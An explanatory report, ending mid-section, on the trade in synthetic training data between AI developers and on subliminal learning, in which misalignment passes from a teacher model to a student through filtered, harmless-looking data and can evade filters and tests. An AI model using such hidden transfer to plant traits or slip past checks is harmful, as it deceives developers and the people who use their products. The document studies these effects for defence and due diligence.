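# Licensing and Liability for Synthetic Training Data Sold Between AI Developers

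## How model-written data is made, bought and sold

Synthetic data is training data that an AI model has written, wholly or in part. AI developers generate much of it for their own use. They also buy it from specialist firms that produce datasets to order and from resellers that disclose little about where their data came from. These sales raise licensing questions, chiefly whether the seller had the right to generate the data with the model it used and what the buyer may do with it. They also raise liability questions, because a model can acquire unwanted behaviour from its training data and then harm someone who had no part in the sale.

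### Basic terms

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, software runs examples through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model's output moves closer to the examples. Developers measure the examples in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the first round of training can use trillions of them. A developer can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. The trained model that the developer starts from is called the base model.

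Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can pick up traits, meaning behavioural tendencies such as a bias or a readiness to give harmful advice.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and fine-tune them, though the licence may set conditions. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send questions and receive text in reply.

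### Routes of supply

In the simplest arrangement, a developer has one of its own models write the data and trains another on it. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, uses several teacher models, each specialised in one field, to train a single student model, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on China's data companies that the business site Huxiu republished from the outlet Guixingren. No data is sold, but the developer may still be bound by licence conditions if its teacher was derived from another company's open-weight model.

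A developer can also pay for answers from another company's model and train on them, which is economically a purchase of data. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) treats the token as the smallest unit of data traded, with API charges as its price. This method is cheap and quick. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026, roughly "The Hidden World of Large-Model Data"), an article from the outlet Z Finance, reports that many Chinese teams used it to reach 80 to 90 percent of the performance of leading models. Providers of closed models often forbid the practice in their terms, and the White House has accused Chinese entities of it. Tom's Hardware also describes Chinese resellers of discounted access to Anthropic's model Claude that keep their customers' prompts and the model's answers and sell them as training data. China's Ministry of State Security has cautioned developers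 about such relay services, according to Jiang's *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (2026).

Free public datasets are another source. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University released an early one, Alpaca, which contains 52,000 instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. Whoever posted a free dataset may still have attached a licence to it, and may have broken the model provider's terms by generating it.

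Larger developers commission datasets. The best-documented case is the dataset that DatologyAI, a firm that assembles training data, produced for Trinity Large, an open-weight model from the American company Arcee. DatologyAI says the dataset contains 20 trillion tokens, over 8 trillion of them synthetic. According to The Decoder, the synthetic part consists of 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web text, around 1 trillion of multilingual data and roughly 800 billion of code. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) states that Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion tokens. The synthetic tokens therefore equal about 40 percent of the full dataset, or 47 percent of the training total. DatologyAI's team helped write the report, so these figures come from the two parties to the deal.

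Most of Arcee's synthetic text began as human writing. According to VentureBeat, the aim was to rewrite raw web text, such as blogs and Wikipedia articles, to convey the same information in fewer tokens, rather than to teach a small model to talk like a larger one. The result is still synthetic data because a model chose the wording, and a careful buyer would want to know which model. In *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, the market commentator seanzcai describes narrower commissions, in which laboratories ask vendors for records of step-by-step reasoning in a format the laboratories specify.

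The remaining route, the sale of tasks for reinforcement learning, is harder to recognise as a trade in synthetic data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sellers supply the instruction and the grader, and often an environment for the model to act in, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program. Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people in this business for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. One, a laboratory researcher, complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that they have an AI model write the software from loose instructions. The buyer's model then generates text inside the environment, and some buyers fine-tune on the successful attempts. The finished training set can therefore contain the work of both the seller's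 model and the buyer's. The seller may not know this, and one founder said it would be "pretty hard to answer" how much customers used the product to produce fine-tuning data.

### Sellers, prices and volumes

Most published prices are for material that people or companies produced. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 24 deals from 2020 to 2025, including News Corp's licence to OpenAI, worth more than $250 million over five years, and HarperCollins's licences to Microsoft at $5,000 a book. None of the 24 is for model-written data. The list draws on announcements, company filings and press reports, and its compilers warn that most transactions stay private.

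A trade in company records has since developed. Google paid $10 million in August 2026 for the data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including 100 million emails, according to Newsroom America's digest *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). The digest also describes a broker of failed start-ups' files that has handled over 150 deals. A set of such files typically sells for between $10,000 and $100,000, according to heise online's *Lucrative internal data*. In China, Guixingren's article on Huxiu puts the price of a single record of a user's behaviour at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and that of a full record of someone carrying out a piece of work at about 10,000 yuan. Human origin has also become a selling point. ISBNdb, which sources printed books for AI companies, recommends old ones because no model can have written them, according to 404 Media's *AI Companies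 Are Buying Tons of Old Books*.

Training tasks are hard to classify as human-written or model-written, since an outsider cannot tell how much of a task a person wrote. Their prices are better known than most. The people who spoke to Barber and Denain mostly put a task at $200 to $2,000, though complex software work can reach $20,000, and contracts at six or seven figures a quarter. An exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as one that lets the seller supply other laboratories. The sellers include Mercor and Surge, which used to deal mainly in human-labelled data, and younger firms such as Fleet. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that Fleet reached a valuation of $750 million. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year.

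The figures for plainly synthetic data are much poorer. The Arcee commission gives a volume, and Z Finance's article on Huxiu gives something closer to revenue. It reports that Chinese data companies ran large numbers of accounts on the best closed reasoning models, and on strong open-weight ones, to collect their long chains of reasoning. The companies tidied the format, had people check a few, and sold the result to model developers as premium data. Several companies' revenue rose within months to tens of millions of yuan, and in some cases past 100 million. The article puts China's whole budget for advanced training data at between one and two billion yuan, so these would be substantial sums if they are right. People in the industry expect the business to fade, because large developers can distil for themselves.

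A purchasing manager quoted in the article says developers paid for the data because departments had data budgets to use up and because an outside supplier could act as go-between for work on the edge of copyright and privacy law. If the manager is right, buyers pay partly to distance themselves from the source of the data.

### Synthetic data sold as something else

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that in any sale of data, the buyer has to examine the dataset to judge it, but can copy it once they have. If buyers rely on samples and the seller's word instead, a dishonest seller can pass off cheap model output as expert work.

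Z Finance's article describes an order by a leading model developer in Beijing for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming, at 5 million yuan, or 50 yuan (roughly $7) each. The main contractor kept about 40 percent and passed the work on at 30 yuan an item. A second contractor kept half of that and split the job among campus agents, and the students who did the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. Because the developer could inspect only 3 to 5 percent of a delivery, the contractors polished the first 5 percent and used a script to fill in the rest.

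A random 3 percent sample of the order in this story would contain 3,000 items, about 2,850 of them filler, and no competent inspector would miss that many. The trick works only if inspectors sample from the front of the file or cannot tell filler from expert work. Huxiu's summary calls the filler synthetic data, but it may not have come from a language model, since a script can also fill a template. The article names neither the developer nor the contractors, and credits the story to Guixingren. It illustrates how the fraud could work, but gives no indication of how common it is.

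The same article offers stronger evidence from a named researcher, Jinyan Su, who works on the later stages of model training. Su says that, apart from a few leading firms, the many small start-ups sell almost only synthetic data, which a person at most skims. Some generate it on free personal accounts, at a cost close to zero. Guixingren's article lists synthetic data with an expert's endorsement among the trade's rumoured grey practices. The worry extends beyond China. A researcher at a newer AI laboratory asked Barber and Denain about contractors, "How do you make sure they're not just using LLMs [large language models]?" A contractor who pastes in a chatbot's answers turns a human dataset into a synthetic one, possibly without the seller or the buyer knowing.

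Will Brown of Prime Intellect claimed more broadly in June 2026 that American sellers use rival laboratories' models to build training tasks and sell the tasks to both. Brown is well placed to know but also has an interest in the matter, since Prime Intellect runs a hub for training environments, which Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* presents as a distinctive product. Barber and Denain's interviews make parts of the claim plausible. People build environments with AI models, and sellers supply the same tasks to several laboratories. The interviews don't establish whose models the sellers use, and the licensing question depends on that.

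These sources are a weak basis for generalising, and they cannot be used to estimate what share of purchased training data was written by models. The Arcee commission has named parties and a volume. The Chinese accounts give prices but don't name the buyers, and they come from republished articles that partly draw on one another. Barber and Denain collected their evidence first-hand, but from unnamed people and about tasks rather than finished text.

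### An invented case

In this invented example, a data seller downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it, and has it write 50,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. The seller filters the solutions for errors and offensive text, then sells the dataset to an AI developer for $400,000. That price is realistic. It works out to about $8 a solution, close to what the Beijing developer reportedly paid per item, and the total is within the $300,000 to $500,000 range that one researcher quoted to Barber and Denain for training-task contracts.

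The buyer trains its own model on the solutions. That model descends from the same open-weight base as the seller's teacher. The buyer puts it into a product, which later gives a user harmful advice on a subject unrelated to mathematics. The fault may have come from the shared base, from other data the buyer used, or from the seller's teacher through subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data unrelated to it in meaning. At the time of the harm, neither company knows which of these was the source.

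In the closed-teacher version, the seller pays for access to a closed model and uses it to write the solutions, although the model's terms forbid using its output to train other models. The filtering, price and harm are the same as in the open-weight version. The buyer's model is still built on the open-weight base, so the teacher and student no longer share a base. In the open-weight version, both companies took the base under the same licence and can read its conditions. Here, the seller has broken terms that it accepted but the buyer never saw.

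## How traits pass through data that looks harmless

Distillation can pass on more than the skill a developer wants to copy. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student model can acquire its teacher's traits from data unrelated to them, such as lists of numbers. *Nature* published a later version in April 2026. Other groups have since repeated the experiment, worked out parts of the mechanism and found many settings where the effect is weak or missing.

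### The original experiment

The teacher and the student start as the same model. To make the teacher, the researchers either fine-tune the model or give it a system prompt, an instruction it reads before each request. They might tell it that it loves owls, for example. They then ask the teacher for something unrelated. In the best-known version, they give it a few numbers and ask for more, and it answers with a list such as 285, 574, 384. A filter removes any answer that contains anything other than numbers in the right format. The researchers then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, without the owl instruction, on the remaining requests and answers. Finally, they ask this student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

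The datasets are small. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reran the experiment with the original code. Each teacher model wrote 30,000 answers, and the researchers kept 10,000 of them for training.

Cloud and colleagues also trained control students on numbers generated by the original model without any instruction, because training on numbers might change a model's preferences regardless of the teacher's. According to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the control students.

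Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment can pass to a student too, which should concern a buyer of training data more than a fondness for owls. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers would not want, such as giving harmful answers. The researchers used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure computer code. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output, but the student trained on the remaining numbers still became misaligned. In a version closer to commercial practice, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and showed no sign of misalignment. Students of the misaligned teacher again became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

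In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment using number sequences from a teacher model whose system prompt made it misaligned. After ordinary fine-tuning on these sequences, 29.55 percent of the student model's valid answers were misaligned. This figure depends on their model and questions, so it can't be used to predict how often a commercial model would give misaligned answers.

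Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a far simpler network that classifies handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated that experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs that stand for nothing. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial parameters as the teacher and trains on images of random noise, learning to match the teacher's three extra outputs. Its training includes no digits or digit labels. It still classified 55 percent of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 26 to 76 percent across runs.

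### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student model and its teacher start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small step of training the student to imitate the teacher moves it towards the teacher, whatever the training inputs are.

The teacher and student start with the same parameters, θ, and the teacher's own training moves it by a small step d, to θ + d. For any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately Jd, where J is the matrix that gives the change in each output per unit change in each parameter.

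The student now tries to match the teacher. If it moves by a small step s, its outputs change by approximately Js, so half its squared error is

½|Js − Jd|²

At the start, where s = 0, the gradient of this error is −JᵀJd. Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction, so with a learning rate η (a small positive number that sets the size of the step), the student moves by

s = η JᵀJd

The inner product of the two movements shows whether they point the same way:

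d · s = η dᵀJᵀJd = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

A squared length is never negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher. The product is zero only when Jd is zero, meaning that, to this level of approximation, the teacher's training did not change its outputs on the chosen inputs. The argument holds even if the inputs are unrelated to what the teacher learned.

A student can move towards its teacher without acquiring all of the teacher's traits. In a model with two parameters, for example, the teacher's training might raise both by 1, while the numbers the teacher writes depend only on the first. Training on those numbers then raises the student's first parameter and leaves the second unchanged. If the liking for owls depends only on the second parameter, the student gets none of it. If the liking equals twice the second parameter minus the first, it goes up in the teacher but down in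 the student.

The theorem also covers only one small step, while real training takes thousands. At each step in a full run of the digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that improves imitation with the direction that improves digit reading. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction), but they agreed slightly on 78 percent of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component from each step, the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its digit accuracy fell to 10 percent. In this network, then, the trait passes to the student through a very slight bias that adds up over many steps.

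### The shared base

The derivation no longer holds when the student starts from different parameters, because it then differs from the teacher in many ways unrelated to the trait. Experiments by Cloud and colleagues mostly support this. Numbers generated by a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano passed on its preferences to a student built on the same model, but not to one built on Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier checkpoint (a saved state of a model). The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, states the condition slightly more loosely, requiring the "same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

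Later work suggests that the condition is a matter of degree. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) tested which shared components of the digit network matter. The student could still learn to read digits when they gave its inner layers new random values, and even a different design, if it had enough extra outputs to imitate. However, its final layers had to be compatible with the teacher's. When they randomised the layer that turns the network's internal representation into digits, accuracy fell to chance. The finding does not carry over directly to language models, because a language model uses the same final layer to produce both the numbers and the answer about owls.

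In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the condition in small language models from two research families, Pythia and OLMo. These families include versions that differ only in their initial random parameters or in the data used for pretraining, the first round of training. Tang and colleagues trained many students for each kind of teacher-student pairing and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

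| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial parameters and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
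| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer was statistically detectable in every row, so a shared base is not strictly necessary, but it makes a very large difference. The medians overstate transfer between unrelated pairs because they leave out students that did not stand out from the controls. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models also came after training so long that the student's general language ability had deteriorated. There were outliers, though, including a gain of 61 points between Pythia models that shared neither initial parameters nor data order.

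The advantage of a shared base disappeared when Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of on finished text. Sellers of finished text don't supply these probabilities, so the table better reflects what happens in a sale. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that transfer between unrelated models may be easier when the text covers a broad range of subjects.

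They also found that some checkpoints passed traits on effectively but picked them up poorly, while others did the reverse. A seller that tests by training a copy of its own model on the data and sees no change therefore cannot assume that a buyer's model will be unaffected.

### What the student learns from the numbers

Early explanations attributed the transfer to particular tokens. Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled, so that making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write certain numbers, and vice versa. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Schrodi and colleagues (ICLR 2026) still found transfer when they trained only on tokens without such links. Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal instead to "divergence tokens", the points in a sequence where teachers with different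 preferences would write different things. According to Brockers and colleagues, these make up about 5 percent of tokens and carry most of the signal. When Schrodi and colleagues excluded them from training, the transfer disappeared.

The order of the numbers seems to matter more in some models than in others. Shuffling them across a teacher's answers sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Google's open-weight Gemma models. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained, compared with only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo.

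A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that can push a model's behaviour in a particular direction when added to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. Blank and colleagues use this idea to explain how the signal gets from the data into the student. They found that an instruction to love an animal acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that a student trained on numbers the teacher wrote develops a similar vector. Cancelling the vector in the teacher while it wrote the data stopped almost all of the transfer, and cancelling the change along the vector's direction in a trained student removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. Morgulis and Hewitt's *Subliminal Steering* (2026) directly supports this explanation, since a vector placed in the teacher partly reappeared in the student at the same layers.

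This account also covers teachers made by prompting, which the theorem does not. An instruction does not alter the teacher's parameters, so d, the change in them, is zero and the derivation does not apply. If the instruction works like a steering vector, the student still has a definite change to imitate.

Steering vectors also suggest a reason why some traits fail to pass. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals in Qwen. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the steering vector could not change the model's stated favourite, and subliminal learning did not occur. Tang and colleagues found a similar association in Pythia, but could no longer detect it after accounting for the strength of each teacher's preference, which is simpler to measure. The two groups also disagree about whether the effect needs an adaptive optimiser, a common type of training algorithm that scales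 each parameter's updates separately. Blank and colleagues concluded that it does, but Tang and colleagues produced the effect without one by using a much higher learning rate.

Liu and colleagues describe transfer as a gradual drift along a trait direction. They scored each of the teacher's answers by how much more probable it was under the biased instruction than under neutral ones. A biased teacher writes what its bias makes probable, so its answers score above zero on average, although any single answer may not. They also measured how far training on the answers moved the student towards the trait. For single answers, the correlation between score and movement was weak, between 0.05 and 0.27. For ten groups of answers sorted by score, it was 0.77 to 0.85 after 200 training steps. Averaging over groups would raise the correlation anyway, but the pattern fits the slight, accumulating bias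 that Kitkana and Arora saw in the digit network. A penalty on the drift cut the rate of misaligned answers from 29.55 to 6.45 percent.

Two further experiments suggest that the meaning of the data does not matter to the transfer. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student, which made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They calculated which numbers in lists of truly random numbers made a small Llama model less likely to name the elephant, and left those out of the training signal. With 27 percent of the numbers left out, the share of answers naming the elephant rose from 17 to 80 percent. Leaving out the same share at random changed almost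 nothing. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between versions of one model trained from different random starts. A trait can therefore come from the way someone selects data, even if no model with that trait wrote any of it.

### Replications and failures

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the main result on Qwen. They also found that preferences for politicians passed from teacher to student more strongly than preferences for animals. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. Training on chess opening moves also passed on preferences, though less effectively than training on numbers.

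Traits did not always transfer in the same study. Ministral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, showed almost no effect for any trait or task, and van der Weijden and colleagues could not explain why. Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's animal, including with elephants, dogs and tigers. Training could also damage the student more generally. In the animal experiments, the share of Qwen's answers that properly named an animal fell from about 99 percent to about 50 percent.

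Results for Llama conflict. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found no effect in Llama 3.1, while Liu and colleagues found a weak one in the same version. In the online discussion of *Subliminal Learning*, someone who appears to be one of the researchers reported that they could not transmit "wealth seeking behavior". *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* calls the effect "very brittle" and notes that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits a given training process will pass on.

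Nief and colleagues make the fullest case for scepticism. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model's parameters and training a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In their tests, transfer was strongest at an intermediate rank, which varied by animal, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student, trained with Qwen's standard prompt, named the wolf 50 percent of the time with that prompt and 13 percent without it, not far above the untrained model's 9 percent. They concluded that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour.

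In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026), Feng found that preferences passed at every rank, and also when all the parameters were trained, given enough data and a learning rate suited to each rank. At low ranks, the trait passed with 10,000 examples, while full fine-tuning approached the same strength only as the dataset grew towards a million. Adding new examples helped more than repeating the same ones. Feng also found that a trait can seem not to have passed because of how it is measured. In one run, the model's sampled answers showed no sign of the preference for a thousand steps, although the underlying probability of "cat" was already rising.

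This reply resolves the question about rank but not the one about the system prompt. A developer that trains with one system prompt and deploys with another may see a much smaller effect than the main reported figures.

### Related traits

Most of these experiments test only whether the student acquired the teacher's own trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers favourite colours, animals or cities, 30 of each, and measured how the student's probability of naming every item in the category changed. In 678 of 900 cases, some other item gained more, relative to its starting level, than the teacher's favourite did. In 508 of them, an item from the favourite's own group did so, such as a colour of similar hue. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could increase the student's probability of naming green by a larger proportion than its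 probability of naming emerald.

The pattern appeared in all five models that Zhao and Zhong tested, always with teacher and student built on the same model. They studied only harmless preferences, so their results don't show which traits would be related to a harmful one. But a developer that knows of a fault in the teacher and checks the student only for that fault could miss a related one.

### The two versions of the invented case

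In the open-weight version, the seller fine-tunes a teacher from the same base as the buyer's model, then sells 50,000 worked mathematics solutions. This resembles the experiment in which a misaligned teacher wrote correct mathematical reasoning. The seller's filter for errors and offensive text would give little protection, because Cloud and colleagues filtered for both correctness and alignment and the trait still passed.

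Subliminal learning is still only one possible cause of the harm. In the theorem, the teacher passes on its difference d from the shared base. If the base was already prone to giving harmful advice, the buyer's model was too, before the purchase. The seller's data could be to blame only if the seller introduced or strengthened the fault by fine-tuning the teacher or giving it an instruction. A seller can do this by accident, as happened with the teacher trained on insecure code.

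If the buyer trains a small LoRA add-on, 50,000 examples should be enough for the trait to transfer, since that is five times the usual experimental dataset. If the buyer trains all the parameters, Feng's results make transfer less certain, although a worked solution contains far more text than a list of numbers, so the counts are not directly comparable. The buyer probably also mixed the solutions with other data or started from a base model it had already trained further. Either would be a departure from the conditions in which the effect is strongest. The base model might also be one that, like Ministral, shows almost no effect.

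In the closed-teacher version, the teacher and the buyer's model have no common base, so hidden transfer is a much weaker explanation for the harm. It can't be ruled out, given the results of Tang and colleagues, particularly because worked solutions are prose and can carry more than numbers can. But the buyer's own base model and other data are more likely sources. So the seller that broke a model provider's terms is less likely to have passed on a hidden fault than the seller that kept to an open licence.

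## What tests can reveal about a dataset or a model's ancestry

A buyer can test a dataset for hidden traits before training on it, during a small trial run, or while training the final model. If harm is discovered later and the records are missing, other tests can help establish which models a product descends from. Nearly all of these tests require something the tester may not have, such as the weights of the teacher's base model or a list of possible teachers.

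### Reading and filtering the data

Filters can remove visible hints of a trait without removing the trait. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, instructed a teacher model to love lions and asked it to continue lists of people's names. A rule-based filter left 24,857 lists. GPT-4.1, instructed to flag even subtle references to lions, cut these to 5,590, removing every Lionel, Leo and Leon. The researchers did the same for eight other animals. In all nine cases, student models trained on the remaining lists still strongly picked up the teacher's preference.

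Closer study of the text doesn't help much either. In an experiment in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, GPT-5.4-mini was given number lists from a teacher model that favored one animal. Over many rounds, it proposed system prompts that might have produced the lists and received a score for each. In 20 runs, it never named the animal, and its guesses included an instruction to be "a strict numeric puzzle solver".

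The more promising tests run the data through a model, because someone who sees only the text cannot compare it with what the teacher's base model would have written. The same paper cites reports that deliberately planted traits can survive data-level defences and pass from one model family to another.

### Searching for a trait nobody has named

The paper's own method, SALVE, tries to recover the instruction that gave the teacher its trait. Suppose the teacher wrote the data under a system prompt s\*. A tester can give the base model some other prompt s and measure how badly it predicts the data. On average, this prediction loss splits into two parts:

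loss(s) = H + D(s\*, s)

H is the unpredictability of the teacher's answers, which is the same for every s. D measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers under s differ from those under s\*. D is never negative, and it is zero when s is the teacher's prompt. The prompt that best predicts the data should therefore be the one the teacher had.

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so SALVE first finds a "soft prompt", a set of numbers that stands in for the words of a prompt and makes the data as predictable as possible. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt in words, and builds up the reply sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that predict the data best.

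In the standard number experiment on Qwen, SALVE named the teacher's animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that it builds on named the animal in 7, and the other methods tested never did. SALVE doesn't need a list of suspected traits or a trained student, but it needs the weights of the model behind the teacher. It also found traits in data that barely changed Llama students, so a positive result doesn't mean that the buyer's model will acquire the trait. When the researchers diluted the data with unrelated numbers, SALVE needed about the same share of teacher data to start naming the animal as it took to start changing students.

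SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector instead of an instruction. In about a third of those runs, the search produced a prompt that named the animal but selected a different one. This lower reliability matters for bought data because a seller's teacher is more likely to have acquired a fault through fine-tuning than through an instruction to be harmful. The best evidence on false alarms comes from ordinary preference data, which pairs a better answer with a worse one. For this data, SALVE almost always returned generic prompts with no hint of the traits under test. The recovered prompts can contain invented details, so a person still has to interpret them.

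Egan and colleagues propose STIFLE, a method that compares several datasets written by one teacher model. The tester fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same base model on each dataset and records how its parameters change. The method assumes that the trait changes the student's parameters in much the same way each time, while the skills the student learns vary with the task.

Suppose four datasets move the student 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 units toward the trait, and 2, 2, 10 and 10 units toward mathematical skill. The average movement is 1 unit toward the trait and 6 toward mathematical skill, so mathematics dominates. But the variance, which measures how much the movement differs between datasets, is 0.01 for the trait and 16 for mathematics. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.375 for mathematics, so the trait stands out.

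For a full model, the same operation is

û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average movement of all the parameters, S is the matrix of their variances and covariances across datasets, and û is the estimated trait direction. Egan and colleagues prove that û points almost entirely along the trait under certain conditions. The main ones are that the trait passes much more consistently than any skill and does not rise and fall with the skills.

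Researchers tested STIFLE on nine animal preferences and ten tasks, including mathematical reasoning and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the trait direction from the other nine tasks and removed it from the student model's update. This suppressed the preference without harming performance on any task where they could measure performance. To identify the trait, they instead pushed the student far along the direction, and it began to mention the animal when asked unrelated questions, such as simple sums or capital cities.

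STIFLE always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, and Egan and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. They used one Qwen model and studied only preferences created by a system prompt. A buyer with a single set of mathematics solutions could not apply the method properly, and splitting the set would probably not help, since each part would teach much the same skill. The seller could apply it more easily, because it can have its teacher write datasets on many subjects.

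### Comparing gradients with known traits

Hadley and Gultepe tested a check that takes less compute because it requires no training. They ran the data through the unmodified base model and computed the average gradient, which shows the direction in which training on the data would initially push the model's activations. They then compared this direction with steering vectors for known animals.

In Gemma, the gradients from a steered teacher's data matched that teacher's vector more closely than the other vectors. The pattern was weaker in Llama. For teachers that got their preference from a system prompt, the gradients revealed nothing in either model. The activations alone gave no sign of the animal in any test.

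The check also works only for traits whose vectors the tester already has. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that they would probably not have identified the signal without the correct vectors. They report correlations but not rates of correct and false detections, so a buyer could not yet use the result to accept or reject a delivery.

### A trial run

A buyer can also test the data by training two student models from the same base model, one on part of the purchased data and the other on comparable data from a teacher model without the suspected trait. The buyer then asks both students the same questions and compares their answers.

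The second student is a control, like those in the original experiment, and later results confirm that it is needed. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's animal preferences while training it on neutral data in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. The probabilities rose and fell irregularly, and they moved more for animals that the model already favoured. The correlation between starting probability and later variation was 0.83 for mathematical reasoning and 0.87 for number lists. A buyer that compared the trained model only with its base could mistake this movement for a hidden trait.

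The number of answers required depends on how rare the bad behaviour is. Suppose the control gives a harmful answer 1 percent of the time, and the buyer wants to detect a rise to 3 percent. The buyer accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in either direction and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise, which statisticians call 80 percent power. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

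n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 765

The buyer therefore needs about 765 answers from each model. On average, the control would give about 8 harmful answers and the other student about 23. If the rates were ten times lower, at 0.1 and 0.3 percent, the buyer would need about 7,800 answers from each.

These figures apply to a single trait that someone has chosen to test. A buyer that tests 20 independent traits at the 5 percent level has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5 percent by 20 fixes this, but raises the requirement to about 1,460 answers per model for each trait, or about 58,000 across both models and all 20 traits. The formula also treats the two students as fixed. Another student trained on the same data might behave differently, so the buyer should train several on each dataset.

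A test may fail to detect a trait only because its conditions differ from those in which the trait appears. Nief and colleagues found that changing the system prompt after training can hide a trait. In one of their tests, the change cut the share of answers naming the wolf from 97.9 to 0.9 percent. Egan and colleagues found that student models trained on step-by-step reasoning showed little of the trait when asked for a one-word answer, and more when asked to reason first. A buyer of worked mathematics solutions should therefore request answers in the same format as the solutions in at least some of its tests.

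The training method also affects whether a trait transfers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports that Llama students showed almost no transfer under the usual method, but acquired the teacher's preference when the researchers trained only the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into numbers. The trial should therefore use the training method, system prompt and base model planned for the final product. A trial on a smaller model from another family would cost less, but it could easily miss the trait because that model would not share a base with the teacher.

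### Keeping the student close to its base model

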